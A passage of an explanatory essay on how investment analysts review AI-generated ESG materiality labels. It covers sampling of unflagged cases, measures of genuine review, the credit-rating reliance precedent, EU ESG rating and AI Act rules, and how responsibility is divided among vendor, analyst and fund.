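The case for this step rests mainly on the arithmetic of independent evidence, since no experiment here isolates its effect, though some practitioners do ask for it. *Combining AI and Domain Expertise to Assess Corporate Climate Transition Disclosures* (Colesanti Senni, Schimanski and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that reads a company's report and answers 64 yes-or-no questions about its climate plans, with an explanation and the source passages. In a trial with 28 experts from 26 institutions, 81% found that it summarised the relevant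 content correctly without making things up, but some still wanted to compare its answers with third-party data. These are users' opinions rather than measured error rates, and even a perfect answer would only establish what the company had disclosed.

An analyst who has time to check only one source should choose the one most likely to contradict the output. If the label is "not material", the analyst should look for evidence of harm or financial loss. A flag calls for evidence that the problem is small or that the tool matched the wrong company.

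### The decision and the log

The 85% probability is far above the 10% threshold, so the analyst marks water as material. She gives her reason in two sentences: "The authority cut pumping at the dry-basin plant in April. The tool's passages cover only group totals." The company or a colleague can then dispute either fact.

Without the register entry, she might have disagreed with the tool but been unable to prove her case. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party should settle such disagreements, because people can drop a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. They didn't test this suggestion. A sensible version would be to give a colleague the evidence and both conclusions, without saying which came from the tool.

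Whether the analyst accepts the label or overrides it, the log should record her first judgement and her confidence in it, the label, the sources she opened, her decision, the reason and the time she took. If only overrides need a form, accepting the label becomes the easy option. But a log can also discourage analysts from accepting labels. *Where AI Ends and Investment Judgment Begins* (2026), a CFA Institute post, cites research that professionals use AI too little when supervisors can see them using it, even when it improves their accuracy. An analyst who expects her manager to count agreements may override good labels to look independent, so the manager should judge her on whether her decisions were right.

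### Which cases deserve a reviewer

An analyst with too many files will probably do this badly, as the drop in accuracy among FactSet's busier users suggests. The files to review first are those with the highest value of

P(output is wrong) × P(review finds the error) × cost of the error / review time.

By this rule, reviewers check "not material" labels for water at drinks companies long before the same labels at telecoms companies. The first term is hard to estimate for each file, but one easy proxy is disagreement between models.

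Kokubu (2026), in *Limited Marginal Benefit of Reasoning-Heavy LLM Deployment in ESG Narrative Scoring*, measured how much four models disagreed when scoring ten listed Japanese firms. The models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro) read 20 to 30 extracts from each firm's reports and scored the text from 1 to 5 on emission targets, progress tracking and alignment with outside standards. Kokubu measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the four scores, averaged over the three criteria. It ranged from 0.17 for Toyota to 0.65 for the retailer Seven & i, with an average of 0.37. Kokubu proposes human review for firms above 0.6, which were Seven & i, Nippon Steel and Mitsubishi Chemical.

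GPT-5.5, the only model in the study with extended reasoning switched on, differed from each of the others by an average of 0.38 points and cost 5.6 times as much as the other three combined. The 0.6 threshold is only a recommendation. Kokubu took it from the same ten firms and reports no comparison with human scores, so we don't know whether the three firms above it had more scoring errors than the seven below it. Some of the dispersion came from DeepSeek, which scored about 0.4 points higher than the rest, so a firm can end up in the queue because one model scores high rather than because its report is hard to judge.

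Averaging the standard deviations across criteria can also hide a large disagreement on one of them. If all four models give identical scores on two criteria but score the third 5, 5, 2 and 2, the standard deviations are 0, 0 and 1.5. The average is only 0.5, so nobody reviews the firm despite the three-point gap. An investor who uses this method should apply it to each criterion separately.

Dispersion can't reveal an error that all the models make. If four models read a report that leaves out the dry-basin plant and each gives water a 2, the dispersion is zero and the company goes to the back of the queue. Dispersion also can't reveal a bias that raises or lowers all four scores together. Kokubu also points out that the scores describe what a firm wrote and don't verify it, so Toyota's 5.00 rates only its text.

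### Sampling the unflagged cases

To find shared errors, someone has to review cases that nothing singled out. In the example with 1,000 company-topic pairs, 830 were unflagged and 20 of those were material. A random 100 of the 830 would contain 2.4 material topics on average, since 100 × 20 / 830 = 2.4. The chance of getting at least one is

1 − (730/830 × 729/829 × … × 711/811) = 92.6%.

The product has 20 factors, one for each missed topic, and is the chance that the sample contains none of them. The reviewer also has to recognise a material topic when she sees it. If she does so 70% of the time, her chance of finding at least one missed topic falls to about 83%.

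A sample with no missed topics offers only limited reassurance. Even if the 830 pairs included 23 missed topics and the analyst could recognise every one, she would find none in 5% of samples of 100. Sampling is better at revealing unreliable labels. If 870 of the 1,000 pairs were material, the same tool would leave 291 pairs unflagged and miss 174 topics, and a sample of 100 unflagged pairs would contain about 60 of them. The analyst would know within a day or two that the "not material" labels were useless.

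The sample has to be random for the reviewer to estimate how many missed topics remain in the companies she hasn't checked. She may find more missed topics by picking companies that look suspicious, but she can't base that estimate on them. It makes sense to check both kinds of sample and keep the counts separate.

### Signs of a real review

Firms may be tempted to measure review by the share of outputs that analysts override. Suppose an analyst reviews 200 labels and overrides four, or 2%. In 170 cases her first judgement matched the label. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, such cases can't reveal whether she relied on the tool, because she might have reached the same answer alone. The other 30 are informative once someone has established the right answers:

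| | She kept her judgement | She switched to the label |
|---|---|---|
| She was right and the tool wrong | 4 | 8 |
| The tool was right and she was wrong | 0 | 18 |

She gave up eight of her twelve correct judgements, which nobody could tell from the 2% alone.

Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it rated as high risk went on to reoffend. These figures aren't enough to show that officials accepted the ratings blindly, because most ratings may have been low and correct, and the figures don't show which ones the officials accepted.

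Four other measures are more useful:

- **Corrections of planted errors.** A manager puts known errors into the queue and counts how many the reviewer corrects, much as Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people six wrong suggestions in 30 mazes. The errors should resemble real ones, such as a missing plant, and someone must remove them before anyone acts on the results. If she corrects 14 of 20, her true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, so a small difference between two reviewers means little.
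- **Spoiled correct outputs.** The queue also needs outputs that the firm has already confirmed as right. Together with the planted errors, they give the two rates that determine whether review raises accuracy. A reviewer who wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs will usually change none in a test of 20, so this test needs to be larger.
- **Time per case.** An analyst who clears 200 files in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, which is too little to read the passages and search a register. Long times don't prove that she was careful.
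- **Recorded reasons.** A reason should name a fact about that company. "Agree with tool", repeated 200 times, is a formality.

Keeping first judgements also lets reviewers check how often wrong advice overturns correct ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again at least two weeks later with AI advice. The advice made them more accurate overall, but wrong advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't raise that rate, though it made the experts rely more on the AI and made their errors larger.

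A firm can also have some analysts review the same files without the tool. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) made this comparison for court rulings against people who failed to respond to a claim. It counted a mistake as over-reliance only where reviewers without the AI had got the case right. Reviewers who used the AI caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones.

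### Thousands of holdings

An investor with 3,000 holdings and ten topics has 30,000 pairs. At 45 minutes each, reviewing them all would take 22,500 hours, or about 14 years of work for one analyst at 1,600 hours a year. With the same tool and a 10% base rate, there would be 5,100 flags and 24,900 unflagged pairs, 600 of them material. The investor could divide the work like this:

| Cases | Number | Minutes each | Hours |
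|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged pairs at large holdings in sectors with a high base rate | 400 | 45 | 300 |
| Flags that could change an investment, passages only | 900 | 10 | 150 |
| Pairs on which several models disagree strongly | 300 | 45 | 225 |
| Random sample of the unflagged pairs | 300 | 45 | 225 |
| Planted errors and confirmed outputs | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Matching known plant locations to a water-stress map | One job | – | 40 |
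| Total | | | 985 |

That is about seven months of one analyst's time. The case numbers and times are assumptions, and readers can substitute their own. The map replaces hundreds of separate searches because the investor collects one independent source for every company at once. Running extra models costs little by comparison. At Kokubu's prices, the three cheaper models would score 3,000 firms on three criteria for about $450, not counting text extraction.

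Nearly all of the "not material" labels would go unreviewed, so the investor needs the random sample to estimate how often they are wrong. The sample of 300 should contain about seven missed topics. If the analyst finds seven, the full list probably contains between 280 and 1,180. At a base rate of 64%, EFRAG's average for companies' own assessments, the sample would contain about 85 missed topics, and the investor should stop relying on "not material" labels. If the budget shrinks, the investor should cut the random sample last.

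## Who answers for the decision

An investor with 30,000 company-topic pairs will not review most of its "not material" labels, and some of the unreviewed ones will be wrong. Suppose the beverage company's label is one of them. The fund keeps the shares, the neighbours' wells fail, and a client asks how the fund missed the problem. The vendor, the analyst and the head of research can each blame somebody else.

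It helps to separate three duties. The duty to disclose means telling people that a machine-learning tool contributed to the result. The duty to check means examining the output closely enough to find errors. The duty to answer means giving reasons for the decision, correcting it if it was wrong, and bearing the consequences.

A firm can disclose its use of a screening tool, check the tool's labels, or compensate clients for losses without doing the other two. One fund accurately states in every client report that it uses AI to screen for water risk and that the AI can make mistakes, but nobody there opens the files. At a second fund, the analyst finds the cut in the plant's pumping permit and corrects the label, but the fund claims in its brochure that specialists assess every company without automated tools. A third fund compensates its clients for their losses, although it never told them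 about the tool or checked the label.

### The precedent of credit ratings

Investors had a similar experience with credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many laws and contracts required specific actions when a grade changed. A fund that could hold only bonds above a certain grade had to sell any bond that an agency downgraded past that limit, and so did every other fund with the same rule.

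The official response included *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010), from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities. Under these principles, firms could use ratings from credit rating agencies (CRAs) as an input but should make their own credit assessments and not rely "solely or mechanistically" on the agencies. Relying on a rating mechanistically is close to treating it as a verdict, because the rating triggers the decision whatever else the firm knows.

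The FSB's principles covered all three duties. Firms should publish how they use ratings, assess credit risk themselves, and accept that using a rating "does not lessen" their own responsibility. Investment managers of every size should analyse each investment in proportion to its complexity and the size of their holding, or not invest. The FSB allowed an alternative for small institutional investors that can't assess everything, whose trustees could instead make sure they understood the risks of their strategy and the limits of ratings.

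The EU turned the central principle into law in 2013. The provision reproduced in ESMA's *Article 5a Over-reliance on credit ratings by financial institutions* requires banks, insurers, fund managers and other financial firms to judge credit risk for themselves. It also bars them from relying on ratings alone or in a mechanistic way. (ESMA is the European Securities and Markets Authority.)

Reliance on credit ratings fell in the text of some laws. In its peer review of May 2014, the FSB (2014) found that the United States and the EU had passed comprehensive reforms, but that private contracts, investment mandates, internal limits and collateral agreements still relied on ratings. Very few national plans proposed another way to measure creditworthiness. The FSB also warned against replacing ratings with a handful of other measures, since firms that all followed the same new indicator would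 still act as a herd.

The EU aimed to delete the remaining regulatory references to ratings by 2020 if it found suitable alternatives. It evidently didn't find enough. A list by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) includes nine articles of the main EU regulation on bank capital that refer to external ratings.

Funds' own rules came to use credit ratings more in the decade when regulators were trying to reduce reliance on them. Baghai, Becker and Pitschner (2022), in *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets*, used textual analysis to measure how many American and European bond funds' mandates use ratings. By 2020, 94% of the American funds and 65% of the European ones did. The share that did not had fallen by almost half since 2010 in both regions, which implies that use in Europe roughly doubled from a little over 30%.

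A manager whose mandate mentions ratings may still do her own analysis of every bond, so the mention alone doesn't prove mechanistic reliance. But if the mandate bars bonds rated below BBB, she can't hold one even if her own analysis supports it. Nobody knows what the figures would have been without the reforms.

Baghai and colleagues say the pattern fits models in which investors delegate to managers whose interests differ from theirs, and that it points to a lack of practical alternatives. Anyone can check a rating against a limit, even though clients can't observe a manager's reasoning. Sustainability ratings appeal to clients for the same reason. If a pension fund's mandate excludes the worst quarter of companies on a vendor's water score, the score rules those companies out before an analyst examines them. A rule against mechanistic reliance probably won't change that unless clients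 have another way to hold managers to account.

### What vendors have to disclose

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), usually known as the ESG Ratings Regulation, has applied since 2 July 2026. It covers opinions and scores that use an established methodology and a defined ranking system, whatever the vendor calls them. A scale with only a positive and a negative category can count as a ranking system, so a vendor's "material" and "not material" labels may well be ratings under the regulation. Raw data, such as emissions figures or a list of controversies, fall outside the rules.

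The regulation distinguishes an ESG opinion, in which a rating analyst takes part directly, from an ESG score, which an algorithm or statistical model produces without substantial further analyst input. Both are legal. According to ESMA's *Technical Standards under the Regulation* (2025), one respondent to its consultation said that some providers may have no rating analysts, because algorithms calculate the scores "without any analyst discretion". ESMA accepted this possibility and adjusted the information it asks applicants to provide. One comment doesn't show how common such providers are, but an investor shouldn't assume that a person at the vendor has looked at the beverage company.

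Annex III of the regulation requires a provider that uses artificial intelligence in data collection or rating to disclose that use publicly, along with its current limitations and risks. The provider must also explain the AI method to users of the rating and to the companies rated. ESMA had proposed that providers specify the types of AI they use. One respondent wanted more disclosure, including how far providers rely on AI, while another wanted the proposal deleted. ESMA dropped the proposal because it added little to the regulation's own text.

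The final version, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/871* (2026), therefore adds nothing to the public AI disclosure, but it requires providers to describe to users any potential shortcomings of the algorithms or statistical models behind their measures. Neither this text nor Annex III requires an error rate. A provider could accurately write that language models sometimes misread tables, and the analyst still wouldn't know whether that happens in 1% of reports or 30%.

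Some of the other disclosures may help her more than the one about AI:

| What the provider must disclose | What the analyst can learn about the water label |
|---|---|
| Whether the rating assesses risks, impacts or both | Which sense of "material" the label uses |
| Any use of estimates and industry averages | Whether the water figure comes from the company at all |
| Any engagement with the company, including site visits | Whether anyone went to the dry-basin plant |
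| Data quality controls and how often they take place | Whether anyone checks the extracted figures |

The beverage company, like any rated company, should also be able to see the dataset behind its rating on request and point out factual errors, though it may not influence the method or the result. Companies have little reason to report errors in their favour, so this will mostly correct errors that make them look bad, just as appeals mostly correct wrongful exclusions.

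Providers must record who took part in each rating and who approved it, where this applies. They must also record who developed and who approved the methodology. So even if no person looked at an individual score, the records should name someone responsible for the rules that produced it.

An analyst who checks her vendor's status in October 2026 may find that ESMA hasn't yet decided on the vendor. Providers already active in the EU when the regulation entered into force had until 2 August to notify ESMA and have until early November to apply for authorisation or recognition. Meanwhile they can keep operating with a temporary entry in the register, which shows only that they have notified ESMA. Small providers have until 2 November to notify.

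### What the rules leave to the investor

The ESG Ratings Regulation has no counterpart to Article 5a. According to its recitals, which explain the law's purpose but don't create duties by themselves, it isn't meant to regulate how people use ratings. Investors should generally deal with authorised or registered providers, but the regulation doesn't otherwise require a fund that buys a water rating to open the sources, consult a second rating or record why it agreed with the first. The disclosures are meant to let users carry out "their own due diligence" before relying on a rating, but Annex III doesn't require users to read them.

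Under another recital, financial institutions should bear responsibility if someone accuses their products of greenwashing. The European Union has thus made vendors responsible for most of the disclosure and investors answerable for such accusations, while leaving the checking largely to other laws and investors' judgement.

A fund that builds its own tool may also have to disclose information. It falls outside the regulation if it uses the scores only internally. But *And… Score! Asset Managers’ Proprietary ESG Scoring Under Pressure* (National Law Review, 2026), by lawyers at Proskauer Rose, warns that a manager who puts such scores in marketing material may have to publish the same information on its website as a rating provider would. A case study that gives a named company a "low" water risk could be enough to trigger this requirement. The fund would then have to disclose its use of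 AI, but nobody would have to check the label more carefully than before.

### The AI Act and human oversight

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to a duty to check. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, a term the article uses. A separate provision requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

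These duties probably don't apply to the analyst's tool. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness, pricing their life and health insurance, and recruiting staff. It doesn't include screening companies for an investment portfolio or deciding which sustainability topics a company should report. A firm would need to recheck whether the duties apply if its tool also evaluated people, for instance by scoring the creditworthiness of sole traders.

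The duties haven't started, even for systems on the list. The 2026 amendments, which entered into force on 27 July, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as machinery (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

A firm could still adopt Article 14 voluntarily. It is a reasonable checklist for authority and understanding, but asking people to "remain aware" of automation bias is a weak defence against it. The savers in the Bayreuth experiment followed the bank's chatbot about as much after learning that the bank could profit from their choice. This suggests that telling staff about automation bias in annual training won't be enough, although the savers weren't warned about their own bias.

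### Professional duties

The analyst has to do more under her profession's rules than under the ESG Ratings Regulation. Standard V(A) of the CFA Institute's code requires members to have a reasonable and adequate basis for any investment analysis, recommendation or action. The accompanying guidance lets them use outside research if they make reasonable efforts to find out whether it is sound, for example by checking its assumptions, rigour and date. They should understand what goes into a vendor's model and where it is likely to fail, but they don't have to rebuild it.

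A tool's label is therefore not a reasonable basis for a decision on its own. It probably is one if the tool's labels were wrong in 2% of a random sample from the sector and the file contained no evidence against the label. The standard doesn't require analysts to spend 45 minutes on every label, which would be impossible for 30,000 pairs. It applies to how the analyst reached the decision, so an analyst who checked sensibly has met it even if they missed the plant, and a correct guess isn't enough.

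ISSA 5000, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, covers assurance of the sustainability information companies report for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. Assurance practitioners must exercise professional scepticism and evaluate whether information is relevant and reliable enough to use as evidence. This requirement applies equally to a spreadsheet of materiality scores and a letter from a plant manager. The board's auditing standard on quality, ISA 220 (Revised), discusses automation bias.

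If the beverage company's assurer tests the company's assessment by running its own language model on the same reports the company's model used, the assurer could document every step and still have no evidence about the plant in the dry basin. Even with assurance, the company remains responsible for the report and has to answer for leaving out water.

Securities regulators have mostly applied existing duties to AI. ESMA said in a May 2024 statement on retail investment services that a firm's management body remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The statement also covers staff who use public chatbots without their managers' approval. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, reminded its members in June 2024 that its rules are technologically neutral and apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. Neither document specifies how many files an analyst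 should open.

American enforcement has focused on the duty to disclose. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle with the SEC after overstating how much AI they used. The SEC did not have to show that their investment decisions were bad. A firm can therefore get into trouble for exaggerating its automation as well as for hiding it.

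### A signature without control

All these duties tend to end with a person's name on a document. Ben Green argued against relying on this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them, and that requiring it legitimizes faulty algorithms. Requiring oversight also lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff.

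If a new policy requires a signature on each of the 30,000 labels but adds no time to the 985-hour budget for the investor with 3,000 holdings, the analyst has just under two minutes per label. Reading the cited passages alone takes ten. The signature rule then does create responsibility without control, because her name is on every missed topic and she could have prevented very few of them. It also makes the review worse, because it displaces the random sample that would have revealed the error rate.

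But Green's first claim is too broad for investment screens. He studied government algorithms, such as those that assess defendants or welfare claimants, before today's language models existed. The lenders who could adjust credit limits with a slider got better results, probably because they knew things about their customers that the score didn't include. People can control an outcome if they have information, time and the power to change it.

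*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The site manager at the mine has access to the facts about the blockades but also has a bonus that depends on the road. The analyst with two minutes per label lacks the facts, even if her intentions are excellent.

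Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may be involved in a decision to justify it, slow it down or be accountable for it, as well as to correct errors. So a signature can be worth requiring even if it never changes a label, because the client then knows whom to ask. This holds only if the signer had some say in how the firm made the decision. It is a much stronger reason to ask the head of research to sign for the process than to ask a junior analyst to sign for each result.

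Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public should be able to review that case. Johann Laux develops a similar idea in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes principles for designing institutions accordingly. A private fund has no voters, but its board can ask for the results of planted errors and random samples before it accepts "a human reviews every label" as a safeguard.

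To divide responsibility fairly, a firm should hold people accountable for what they control, though a court might divide liability differently.

| Who | What they control | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The method, the data and the description of both | Wrong facts and limitations it kept quiet about |
| Analyst | How she uses the time she has | Whether she opened what she says she opened, and her reasons |
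| Head of research | Cut-offs, deadlines and the size of the random sample | Missed topics in files that nobody had time to open |
| Fund's board | Whether to use the tool and what to tell clients | The decision as a whole, towards clients |
| Beverage company | Its plants and its own materiality assessment | The harm, and any failure to report it |

The client who asked about the wells should therefore get an answer from the fund, even if the vendor made the mistake. The neighbours will find it harder to get one, since they aren't the fund's clients and the vendor has never dealt with them. They can complain to the company. If they find out that the rating exists, they may also be able to write to the vendor, because respondents to ESMA expected to handle concerns from "any third party" about their ratings.
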